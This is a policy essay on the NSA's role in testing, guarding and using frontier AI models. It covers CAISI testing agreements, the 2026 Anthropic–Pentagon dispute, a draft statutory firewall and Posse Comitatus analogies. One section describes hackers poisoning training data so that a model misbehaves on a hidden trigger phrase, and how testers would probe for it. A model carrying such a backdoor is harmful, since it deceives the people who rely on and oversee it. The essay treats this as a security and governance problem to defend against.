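For now, a hardware shortage may limit intelligence agencies' use of AI models in some of the ways a ban would. The agencies lack enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others on their own classified networks, according to a New York Times report summarized in The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The White House has approved $9 billion for more chips, which Congress still had to authorize at the time of the report. The June memorandum also calls for a plan to build high-security computing facilities. If the chips are funded and the facilities are built, agencies will have the computing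 power to run these models, though a firewall could keep the model weights off those systems.

### The Commerce Department's testing agreements

Well before the order, the government was testing unreleased models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In August 2024, CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which NIST announced in *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements gave the institute access to major new models before and after release. Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that they were not legally binding.

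In May 2026 CAISI signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated its older agreements. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

Developers often give the center models with reduced or removed safeguards, because testers learn little about whether a model could write an exploit if it refuses to try. But the agreements also allow testing in classified environments, and evaluators from across the government may take part. Many of them come through a task force called TRAINS, whose members include the NSA, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*. So even when a civilian agency runs the test, NSA staff could work with an unreleased model that has no safeguards.

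NIST's announcement gives no rule on what visiting evaluators may take back to their own agencies. If a model finds an unknown flaw in widely used software during a test, an agency could get the flaw fixed or keep it for spying. The June order creates a clearinghouse, with the NSA among its founders, to find such flaws and coordinate repairs, but it doesn't require testers to report such flaws to it.

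The center lost influence after the order. Administration officials told it to pause its public reports while they implemented the order, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Spy agencies and the Commerce Department had already disagreed about who should evaluate models, as Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) noted in May. In a letter, Republican Senator Ted Budd praised the NSA's expertise but asked the administration to let the center keep working and publish where possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). Under the order, the Commerce Department is only one of the bodies that the lead agencies consult.

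### The NSA as judge, tester, protector and user

The NSA combined defense and offense long before it had a role in testing AI. Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023) explained that the agency's director also heads US Cyber Command, so one person is in charge of cyber defense, cyberattack and electronic eavesdropping. Before his confirmation, the current director, General Joshua Rudd, promised "a strategic balance between the distinct roles" in written answers to the Senate Intelligence Committee (2026).

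The unit that is supposed to help AI companies also has two tasks. Under the June memorandum, the NSA's security partnerships run through its AI Security Center, now called the Super Intelligence Security Center after Trump's preferred term for AI. Its mission, according to the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center* page, is to promote the secure development and adoption of AI in national security systems and among defense contractors. Security and adoption are compatible goals when the NSA protects its own networks, but they conflict when the center's staff see a company's unreleased model while protecting it and are also responsible for getting such models into government.

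"We want access to all the models," NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said in August, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*. He didn't say whether "access" meant using a company's online service, running a copy on government machines, or testing the security of classified networks. He also didn't say whether any developer had already shared an unreleased system. In September, the agency's cybersecurity chief described how AI could help analysts sort through the data the NSA collects, which includes intercepted foreign communications, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (2026).

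The best-documented case of government use involves Mythos, a family of Anthropic models so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company withheld the first version from the public. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the NSA was using this version, Mythos Preview, although the Pentagon, its parent department, had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A US official told The Economist's defense editor that the agency's red teams got their authority to use Mythos through Project Glasswing, Anthropic's early-access program for selected defenders.

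In June, parts of the NSA lost access to the newer Mythos 5 when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic. Some teams may have kept earlier versions under older arrangements, according to Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). The administration later lifted the restrictions. The NSA's access could be withdrawn because Anthropic controlled the model, but the cause in this case was a dispute over exports. Nobody had accused the NSA of going beyond the program's purpose.

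By August, that purpose had widened or other arrangements had supplemented it. Current and former officials told the New York Times, according to Defense One, that the NSA was using Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of US military networks and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in the networks of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. The first use is defensive, but the second could be preparation for an attack. The clearest reported limit on the NSA's use of Mythos is a contract term that was to bar the model from processing Americans' data, and the testing process has no known equivalent limit.

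The NSA may also be helping to decide which models come out. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (Axios), reports that the agency examines unreleased models more closely than the public knows and occasionally slows them, and that the administration "has rejected or pulled back several models." He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, and says the administration also asked labs to pause some research on breaking encryption. He names no rejected model and doesn't explain what legal power officials used. The companies may have agreed to hold their models back, or officials may have relied on something other than the June order. If the account is right, the process works more like a license than the order's text suggests.

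Jay Clayton oversees the NSA as director of national intelligence, and in October Trump also chose him to lead a new Super Intelligence Force that coordinates federal work on AI. The force is meant to keep America in the lead and protect the public, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead* (2026). Wiles had personally approved the arrangement for the NSA to keep using Anthropic's models, according to the report The Decoder summarizes. An official who objected to how the NSA used a submitted model would therefore be complaining to people responsible for getting such models adopted.

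### Whether the NSA should have this role

The first argument for the arrangement is expertise. VandeHei writes that no other federal agency has the expertise and staff to red-team the top models and handle an encryption crisis, and calls the government's approach "smart, proactive thinking." CISA, the obvious civilian alternative for cyber testing, has lost a third of its staff and nearly all its senior career officials, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026) reported that Jim Himes, the top Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could help with hacking and defense, though he also wanted the Commerce Department involved.

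They also argue that companies take part by choice. A developer that distrusts the NSA can, at least formally, withhold its model, which is more protection than most targets of a spy agency have. That protection is weaker if the government can delay the release anyway, and weaker still when the same government is a large customer and has already restricted one leading developer's exports.

Critics object mostly to the secrecy. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, argued that a rulebook meant to protect the public cannot work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who usually opposes AI regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime." Both comments appear in Nolan's article. Secrecy can cause confusion even inside Congress. Mark Warner, the top Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Rudd had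 told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems within hours. A US official later said that Warner had misunderstood an account of a red-team exercise. If a senator with access to classified briefings can misunderstand what he is told, outsiders have little chance of noticing misuse.

The lack of an outside check is the more serious problem for a firewall, because publishing the rules would not show whether anyone followed them. The Federation of American Scientists wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, with the government keeping the final decision. These centers take no money from AI developers, so they have no stake in how a model is classified, but they work under contract to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. They would check whether the NSA had measured a model correctly,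 but not what the agency did with the model afterwards.

Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency in charge instead. That would separate the official who judges a model from the agency most eager to use it. The civilian agency would probably still have to borrow NSA experts for the hardest tests, as CAISI already can, but it could decide which experts see the model, for which tests and for how long.

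## Contracts and statutory charters that limit what agencies may do

A contract, an executive order, a condition on an agency's funding, or a statute could bar the agency from using the models it protects. A statute would be the hardest for the government to undo, but Congress hasn't passed one. For now developers have contracts, and a 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how far a contract can limit the government as a customer.

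### Who can change each rule and who can enforce it

| Instrument | Who can change it | How fast | Who can enforce it in court | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Both parties together, though the government can end it alone | Days or weeks | The developer | Money |
| Executive order | The president | At once | Usually nobody | None, unless another law provides one |
| Funding condition | Congress, and most conditions lapse by themselves | Within a year | Rarely, someone whom the spending directly harms | An order to stop the spending |
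| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house | Months or years, but sometimes days in a crisis | Whoever the statute names, and sometimes others it protects | Court orders, damages or criminal penalties, depending on the text |

Under the standard federal terms for commercial purchases, neither side can change a contract alone. The agency can end it at any time, but normally owes the developer for work done and the costs of stopping, though not for lost profits. If officials broke a contractual ban on using the model, the developer could usually sue only for money, and a court would struggle to calculate damages for something like a month of secret hacking.

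A president can revoke an executive order the same day, perhaps without telling anyone. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a Justice Department opinion that a president who departs from an executive order has modified or waived it rather than violated it. The 2026 testing order also gives developers no enforceable rights.

Congress can use a funding condition to forbid an agency to spend anything on an activity, including salaries, so the ban would cover even a model that a company supplies for free. Officials who knowingly spend money Congress has withheld can go to prison, although prosecutors appear never to have brought such a case. Courts sometimes enforce such bans, as in 2016, when a federal appeals court ruled that medical-marijuana defendants could block prosecutions that Congress had forbidden the Justice Department to fund. But in 2011 the White House science office hosted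 Chinese officials despite a funding ban. Congress's auditors called this illegal, the Justice Department thought the ban unconstitutional in that setting, and no court settled the matter.

A statute stays in force until Congress changes it, and a president who violates one has a weaker legal case than one who acts where Congress has not legislated. For courts to enforce the statute, though, someone must be able to sue over a violation.

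### Forethought's rules for contracts

Forethought wants developers to include rules against helping with coups in both their government contracts and the documents that describe how their models should behave. It also wants models to follow the law, and those that do AI research to refuse to help anyone circumvent security or insert hidden loyalties. It says governments should keep their AI out of partisan politics, buy military AI from several suppliers, and let no single person direct enough of it to stage a coup.

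Forethought concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards, but argues that "technically enforced terms of service" are among those nobody can remove unilaterally. If the supplier controls the software that applies the terms, a government that wants different terms has to persuade the supplier. The argument is weaker for terms that exist only on paper, since the customer can break those. It also partly conflicts with the advice to buy from several suppliers, because a government that does so can drop whichever has the strictest terms.

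### The Anthropic dispute of 2026

US defense and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The terms for the Pentagon's use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without a human decision. In fall 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses." Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

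The court found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts, and couldn't alter or switch off a model once the Pentagon had it. So these were not the technically enforced terms that Forethought has in mind. The Pentagon could probably have ignored them without Anthropic finding out, yet it fought to remove them from the contract, which suggests that purely contractual terms matter somewhat to officials and their lawyers.

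On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, or he might compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry. Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal designation followed in early March and was the first for an American company, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026).

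The Pentagon relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts. Judge Rita Lin in California heard the challenge under the older law, which concerns the risk that "an adversary" might sabotage or subvert a system. On August 27 she ruled that Anthropic did not meet this definition and that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its public criticism. By then, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. It had also moved away from its claim that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, and argued instead that the company might poison a future version. Lin found no evidence for that either. Her ruling lifted the penalties but left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from someone else.

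The other law, from 2018, covers manipulation by "any person" and sends all challenges to the federal appeals court in Washington. In April that court refused to suspend the designation during the case. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict," as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

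On September 25 the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) by two votes to one, with Judge Karen Henderson dissenting. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion gives two main reasons. First, Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Second, a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad had left the Pentagon unsure that Claude would work as needed. The majority rejected the free-speech claim because, in its view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic had refused a contract term, not because it supported AI regulation.

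Lin had read similar evidence quite differently. The refusal that the government kept citing in her court happened while the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dispute over the military operation came from one executive's comment to a software vendor, and Anthropic's chief executive had told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

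The appeals ruling complicates Forethought's argument. A restriction built into the model is close to what Forethought means by a technically enforced term, and the majority counted such restrictions among the grounds for excluding the supplier. The government still can't, on its own, remove the restriction from Claude, but it can stop using Claude, and other suppliers can see what happened to Anthropic. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other vendors who would never hold a veto over the Pentagon.

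Opinions on the ruling differ. The America First Policy Institute, which supported the government in court, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor's power to withhold or alter vital technology creates an operational risk even if the vendor intends no sabotage. This describes the risk fairly, but it would apply to almost any supplier that sets conditions. CCIA, a technology trade group, objects in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the ruling widens the definition of a supply-chain risk. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

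On October 13, Anthropic petitioned the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The case was still open in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), Morse expects the full court to take it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court reversed rulings for the executive. Even a complete victory would only lift the designation, not make the Pentagon accept the two limits.

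### If the government held the weights

Anthropic could resist because it could withhold its next model and its agreement to new terms. A deployed model stays the same until Anthropic trains and delivers a replacement. An agency that already had the weights, and the hardware and staff to fine-tune them, would not need Anthropic's agreement. There would be no negotiation, refusal or lawsuit, and the public would probably never learn which uses the agency had wanted.

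A copy of one model's weights loses value as newer models appear, so a developer keeps some leverage over an agency as long as the agency wants the next model. But an agency that guards the weights would receive each new model as part of its job, so the developer would lose that leverage.

### A review body inside the company

*A red line and oversight Framework for government AI contracts* (2026) addresses the problem of customers holding model weights. A former Google DeepMind researcher posted it on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. The researcher designed the framework with Google in mind and now offers it as a starting point for other efforts. According to the post, no major cloud provider had adopted anything comparable.

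The framework has two red lines. A human must control each decision to use force, and nobody may use the company's AI on bulk data to profile people who aren't already specific subjects of investigation. Seven people would review government contracts against these rules: four from AI research, two from the teams that serve government customers, and one from outside those fields, such as a lawyer. They would report to the company's chief scientist.

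The body could delay a sensitive contract for up to twenty business days but not block it. The chief scientist or chief executive could override its findings in writing, and a yearly report to all AI employees would give the number of overrides. The body could take a finding to a board committee with six of seven votes, or five if the use of force is at issue. To dissolve the body, the company would have to give staff 30 days' notice and disclose any unresolved findings. The body could veto only the removal of the monitoring and suspension tools that detect and stop violations.

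The most useful idea for separating security help from government use is to restrict where models may run. Uses that touch the red lines would stay on systems that the company can monitor and suspend within 72 hours. On isolated government networks, where the customer may hold the weights, the company would supply only narrow models, such as ones for translation, with other capabilities removed so thoroughly that restoring them wouldn't be worth the effort.

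This would restrain a company's own sales department more than a determined government. The Pentagon would probably refuse a 72-hour suspension power, since the June 2026 security memorandum directs agencies to prevent such shutdowns.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most relevant bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would give new powers to a civilian department. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it in July 2026 with two more members from each party. It grew out of their earlier draft, the Great American AI Act, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

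The bill would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security, who would write rules, receive incident reports and license independent verifiers to assess the largest developers. Developers would have to report any unauthorized access to model weights. That might include copying by an agency that was only supposed to guard the weights, though a court would have to decide what "unauthorized" means when the company had given the agency access.

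Under the proposal described in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. No other federal official could restrict a model on those grounds. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court.

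These powers let the government stop a model. The summary mentions neither a power to run one nor a ban on doing so, and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal activity. The NSA could keep its present role of both protecting AI systems and using them.

### What a statutory charter would have to contain

A charter for an agency that protects AI models would need a closed list of permitted tasks, because a general power to "assist with security" could cover almost anything. It would also have to forbid the agency from prompting, fine-tuning or copying the models, or ordering the developer to do so. The charter could give key shares to the developer and two custodians, and none to the agency. It would have to require the agency to send its logs to someone outside the agency and set a deadline for reporting breaches. Penalties should apply to individual officials,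 since a fine on an agency only moves money from one part of government to another.

A charter should name who may sue and in which court, so that claims don't fail because of how they were brought. Judge Lin rejected Anthropic's claim that the president had no authority to order the government-wide ban, partly because the company had not sued under a specific procurement statute. The charter should also let the judge examine classified logs in private, or the government could defeat a case by keeping the evidence secret. It also needs an emergency clause.

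The following wording is illustrative and comes from no bill:

> (a) An agency that helps protect a covered model may perform only the tasks listed in this Act.
>
> (b) No officer, employee or contractor of the agency may (1) submit an input to the model; (2) fine-tune or otherwise alter it; (3) copy its weights or hold a share of the key to them; or (4) order, pay or pressure anyone else to do these things for the agency.
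>
> (c) Paragraphs (b)(1) and (b)(4) do not bar a test to find out whether an intruder has altered the model, if (1) the developer or a custodian requests it in writing; (2) comparing the weights with a verified copy cannot settle the question; (3) the developer or a custodian runs the model on machines with no outside connection; (4) a custodian approves the kinds of input and logs every input and output; and (5) the agency keeps only a written finding. This permission ends after 14 days.
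>
> (d) The agency shall report any breach to the custodians, its inspector general and the congressional intelligence committees within 72 hours.
>
> (e) The developer or a custodian may sue in federal district court, which may order the agency to stop, to delete what it obtained and to pay damages. Anyone who knowingly violates subsection (b) commits a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.
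>
> (f) The president may suspend subsection (b) in writing for up to 14 days. Any longer suspension requires an act of Congress.

As written, subsection (b) would also stop the agency from buying ordinary access to the model. Congress could let staff who have no part in protecting the model buy that access.

### Checking a model that an intruder may have altered

Suppose the agency finds that foreign hackers spent weeks inside a developer's network, and it wants to run the model to check whether the hackers changed it. A flat ban on prompting would forbid this, but a loose exception would let the agency run the model whenever it suspected an intrusion.

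The developer can often check the weights for tampering without running the model. It computes a fingerprint of the current weights and compares it with one that a custodian recorded when training ended. If the two differ, someone has changed the weights, and the developer can restore a clean copy.

The comparison fails if the hackers got in during training, because they might have planted data that trains the model to misbehave when given a certain phrase, leaving no clean copy. Someone has to run the model to look for such behavior. Under subsection (c), the developer would run it, and the agency would suggest inputs based on what it knows about the hackers. If the suspect is one of the developer's employees, a custodian could run the tests instead.

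The clause is weakest when nobody knows what the hidden phrase might be. Testers may then need many thousands of varied prompts, too many for a custodian to approve one by one, so the draft has the custodian approve kinds of input instead. An agency could hide a few of its own prompts among them, for example to get the model to find a flaw in a foreign network's software. The log would record those prompts, but the custodian would need the skill to recognize them. Even then, an official who had read the model's answer could still remember it.

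## The Posse Comitatus Act as a model

The Posse Comitatus Act is the best-known American law that separates helping with a job from doing it. The armed forces may lend police equipment, train them and share information with them, but they may not enforce civilian law themselves. A charter for AI security could borrow this line between support and participation, but it should not copy the Act's enforcement, which relies mostly on the military's restraint.

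### From Reconstruction to the current text

A posse comitatus, Latin for "power of the county," was the group of residents a sheriff could summon to help enforce the law. After the Civil War, federal troops stayed in the South and did similar work, including protecting the right of newly freed Black men to vote. During the presidential election of 1876, they stood near polling places in Florida, South Carolina and Louisiana, and disputed results in those three states gave Rutherford Hayes a narrow victory. Southern Democrats wanted the troops removed. Representative William Kimmel of Maryland introduced the Posse Comitatus Act in May 1878, warning that a president could use the Army to "substitute his will for law." It became law on June 18 (Zdatny, 2026, *Notes on the Posse Comitatus Act*).

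Kimmel's principle was not the main reason the bill passed. In *Newsom v. Trump* (N.D. Cal. 2025), Judge Charles Breyer recounts this history and writes that Congress was in many ways voting on whether Black Americans in the South would be able to vote. By restraining the Army, Congress also took protection away from people who needed it. An AI firewall could do similar harm if it kept government defenders so far from a model that foreign thieves could steal it more easily.

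The current text is a single sentence in the U.S. Code, *Use of Army, Navy, Marine Corps, Air Force, and Space Force* (2021), at section 1385 of title 18. Anyone who willfully uses any part of those five services "as a posse comitatus or otherwise to execute the laws" faces a fine, up to two years in prison, or both. The only exceptions are uses "expressly authorized by the Constitution or Act of Congress." Until December 2021 the sentence named only the Army and the Air Force, although the Pentagon applied the same limits to the Navy and the Marines.

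The sentence leaves open whether lending the police a truck counts as executing the laws. Congress began to answer such questions in 1981 with provisions now in sections 271 to 284 of title 10. They allow the military to give police information it collects during normal operations, lend them equipment and facilities, and train and advise them. But section 275 requires the defense secretary to issue regulations that keep service members from directly participating in a search, seizure, arrest or similar activity unless another law allows it.

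### The tests from Wounded Knee

The courts had faced the same problem since 1973, when armed supporters of the American Indian Movement occupied the village of Wounded Knee in South Dakota for 71 days. FBI agents and US marshals surrounded the village. The Army lent them armored vehicles and ammunition, the Air Force photographed the area from above, and Army officers in civilian clothes gave advice. Prosecutors later charged some of the occupiers and their supporters with obstructing officers who were lawfully doing their duty. The defendants replied that the officers were not acting lawfully if the military's help violated the Act, so the judges had to decide how much military help the Act allowed.

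They came up with three tests:

- **Direct active use.** Did soldiers themselves carry out the law enforcement, for instance by searching or arresting someone?
- **Pervasion.** Did the military's involvement run through the civilian officers' work to such an extent that the operation was no longer really theirs?
- **Military power over citizens.** Did the military subject people to power that was "regulatory, proscriptive, or compulsory," meaning that it directed them, forbade them things or coerced them?

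The choice of test affected how judges ruled. The judge who asked about pervasion in 1974 had few problems with the borrowed equipment but enough doubt about the advisers' influence to acquit. In 1975 another judge, looking for direct active use, ruled that lending equipment, giving advice and taking aerial photographs did not qualify. Courts now usually recite all three tests together, and Breyer thinks they come down to whether the military executed the law or actively helped to, rather than being involved only indirectly.

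Most of the later decisions in the table come from Breyer's review of the case law. The last two rows are his own findings about the troops that President Trump sent to Los Angeles in 2025.

| Case | What the military did | Court's view |
|---|---|---|
| *Hartley* (1986) | The Air Force told civilian authorities about an unidentified aircraft | Allowed |
| *Bacon* (1988) | One Army officer joined a sheriff's drug investigation | Allowed |
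| *Yunis* (1991) | The Navy housed and transported a suspect in FBI custody | Allowed |
| *Kahn* (1994) | The Navy provided ships and backup for the search of a drug-smuggling ship | Allowed |
| *Dreyer* (2015) | A naval investigator searched online for people sharing child pornography, which led to a search warrant | Forbidden |
| *Newsom* (2025) | Marines at a federal building held a man for about 25 minutes until federal officers came | Allowed, as an isolated event |
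| *Newsom* (2025) | Troops blocked roads and formed perimeters during raids | Forbidden |

*Dreyer* is the case closest to AI because the investigator used software and never confronted anyone. He searched a file-sharing network for computers anywhere in Washington state, whether or not their owners had any connection to the military, and gave the results to the local police.

### Support and participation for AI

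For AI, support would include hardening a developer's systems, monitoring its network and responding to intrusions, while participation would include prompting the model, fine-tuning it or directing its outputs. Congress would have to write a new ban to draw this line, because the Act names five armed services but not the NSA, and finding flaws in a foreign network is not executing American law.

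All three tests would be useful in a similar rule for AI. Direct use covers an official who types a prompt or changes the weights. Pervasion covers an agency whose engineers run so much of a data center that they in effect decide which jobs the model does, even if company staff enter the commands. The military power test covers an agency that uses its protective role to give the developer orders, for example by making it cut off a customer. A ban on prompting would miss this.

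The analogy to AI fails on scale. Under the Act, the size of the military's role matters, and the court in *Bacon* allowed the military's involvement partly because it was limited to a single officer. But one official with access to a powerful model could do far more than one soldier doing police work, so an AI rule should not excuse small or isolated use.

### Two borderline cases

Suppose a developer asks an NSA team to watch its outgoing traffic for stolen weights. The team opens some messages to rule out a disguised transfer and finds that the model has described an unknown flaw in a popular router. Opening the messages was monitoring, and the team found the flaw by chance, much as the Air Force found the aircraft in *Hartley*. Warning the developer and the router's manufacturer would still be support. If the team keeps the flaw to break into foreign networks, it is using the model's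 output for its own purposes. The same is true if it starts to pick messages because they look interesting, which would resemble the search in *Dreyer*. Because the difference depends on the team's purpose, the rule should require the team to record a security reason before it opens a message and to hand over whatever it finds.

The other case, in which intruders are inside the developer's network, is harder. The fastest way to find them may be to use the developer's own model, which can read millions of log entries and look for the flaw they used. The agency's responders suggest questions, and company engineers put them to the model. No official uses the model directly, and the company can refuse, so neither direct use nor compulsion is a problem, but the agency's involvement might still be pervasive. The company is still in charge if its engineers choose among the suggestions and keep the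 model working on the company's own systems, but the agency is running the model through the engineers if its responders write every prompt and the engineers only paste them in.

A charter that banned only orders, payment and pressure would still allow an agency to make requests of the company. Breyer's reasoning suggests that saving time should not be enough to justify such requests. Troops staffed traffic points at a cannabis farm in Carpinteria so that federal agents could work faster, and he did not accept speed as a form of protection. A reasonable rule would let company engineers run the model on the company's own network at the agency's suggestion, with every prompt recorded, until the intruders are out.

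### Weak enforcement and wide exceptions

The Congressional Research Service's *The Posse Comitatus Act and Related Matters* (2018) mentions only "a handful of known prosecutions" under the Act and attributes compliance mostly to "military self-restraint." The Justice Department decides whether to prosecute, and it answers to the president who would have ordered the troops in. In the Los Angeles case, the government argued that prosecution was the only way to enforce the Act. Breyer replied that the executive branch would then be enforcing the Act against itself.

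Defendants have more often cited the Act to keep evidence out of court, and they usually lose. The Act provides for fines and prison but does not mention evidence, and judges are reluctant to let a guilty person go free because soldiers helped to catch him. They tend to exclude evidence only when violations are widespread or repeated. In *Dreyer*, the full federal appeals court for the western states, the Ninth Circuit, agreed that the naval investigator had gone too far. It still let prosecutors use what he found, to give the government a chance to correct its own practices first. Exclusion would do even less to protect AI models, because an agency that uses one for espionage seldom needs to show a jury the results. Michael Dreyer could object to the Navy's search only because prosecutors had charged him.

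Lawsuits are the remaining option, but the plaintiff must have suffered a concrete injury. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972) the Supreme Court turned away citizens who objected to Army surveillance of civilians, because they could show only that it discouraged them from speaking. California could sue in 2025 because policing is traditionally a state power and the troops had intruded on it. A developer whose model an agency misused could probably show an injury too. People whom the agency had studied with the model might never find out, and if they did, they would have the same trouble as the plaintiffs in *Laird*.

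The main exception is the Insurrection Act, which lets the president use troops to enforce the law when a state asks for help, when unrest makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts, or when a state is unable or unwilling to protect people's constitutional rights. President Eisenhower relied on it in 1957 to desegregate the schools of Little Rock. The president decides whether these conditions are met, and the law sets no time limit and requires no vote in Congress. *Building Authorities for Domestic Use of the Military that Work* (McCord, 2026) proposes replacing the current patchwork of laws with one statute that has enforceable limits and judicial review.

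Whether the Act applies also depends on who commands the troops. National Guard troops normally serve under their state's governor, and the Act covers them only once the president calls them into federal service. A soldier who may legally direct traffic under the governor can therefore break the law by doing so under the president. An AI agency would have a similar gap if an employee on loan to another office could do what the agency itself may not. A charter should apply to the person and the protected model, whichever office the person works for.

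Officials can also change the status of a place. Cushing and Masnick's *posse comitatus*, a collection of posts on the website Techdirt, describes how the Trump administration declared large areas reaching to the Mexican border to be "national defense areas," where soldiers could arrest migrants as intruders on military land. The Justice Department defended the practice in a 2026 memo. An agency could try something similar by moving a developer's weights into its own facility and then describing everything it did there as running its own systems.

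### The troop deployments of 2025 and 2026

On June 7, 2025, after protests against immigration raids in Los Angeles, Trump called members of the California National Guard into federal service. About 4,000 Guard members and 700 Marines eventually took part in the deployment. Trump relied on section 12406 of title 10, not the Insurrection Act. Section 12406 allows such a call-up in an invasion or a rebellion, or when the president is "unable with the regular forces" to execute federal law.

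California challenged both the call-up and what the troops did afterwards. Breyer ruled against the call-up within a week, but the Ninth Circuit let it continue. He then held a three-day trial on the Posse Comitatus Act and ruled on September 2 that the government had willfully violated it. The troops had accompanied the immigration agency on about three quarters of its operations in and around the city. At a marijuana farm in Mecca, more than 140 miles away, over 300 of them supported about 200 federal agents, although nobody had identified a specific threat there.

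How officials weakened the rules matters most for AI. At a briefing on the day of the call-up, everyone agreed that the Act applied, and the training slides listed twelve forbidden functions. Then an instruction came "all the way from the top" of the Defense Department that four of them, including traffic and crowd control, were allowed, on the grounds that the president had inherent power to protect federal staff and property. At first nobody put this in writing. An Army representative also emailed the civilian agencies, telling them to replace "security" with "protection" and "surveillance" with "detect, monitor, and report" in their requests. If an activity had no "protection" term, the military could not do it.

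If an AI agency's charter made an exception for purposes that the agency names itself, the agency could likewise use the systems it protects and call that use "testing."

Breyer barred the Defense Department from using troops in California for arrests, searches, crowd control and similar work. The Ninth Circuit paused his order within days. In January 2026, it put the appeal on hold until related cases ended (*Newsom v. Trump*, 2026), so no higher court has approved his reading of the Act.

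The Supreme Court had meanwhile taken up a similar call-up in Chicago. In *Trump v. Illinois* (2025), decided on December 23, the majority refused to let the deployment go ahead while the case continued. It read "regular forces" as probably meaning the regular military. On that reading, the president can call up the Guard only if he is unable to enforce the law with the military, a condition that makes sense only where the military may legally enforce the law. The Posse Comitatus Act makes such situations rare, and the government had not named an exception.

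The government had also claimed that guarding federal officers was not "executing the laws," so the Act did not forbid it. Yet it claimed that the Guard had to do this guarding in order to execute the laws, so section 12406 allowed it. The majority found it hard to see how both claims could be true. An agency might similarly call its use of a model "testing" when facing a ban and "operations" when asking for a budget.

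The decision was preliminary, and three justices dissented. Talking Points Memo's *Supreme Court Blocks Trump’s National Guard Occupation of Chicago* reported that Justice Samuel Alito doubted that the Act covers federalized Guard units. Justice Brett Kavanaugh agreed with the result but worried that the Court's reasoning would stop the president from calling up the Guard under section 12406 even if a mob were about to storm a courthouse in Philadelphia and the regular military could not arrive in time. Defenders of a strict AI firewall have to answer the same objection, since a rule that works well in ordinary times might block help that nobody would refuse in an emergency.

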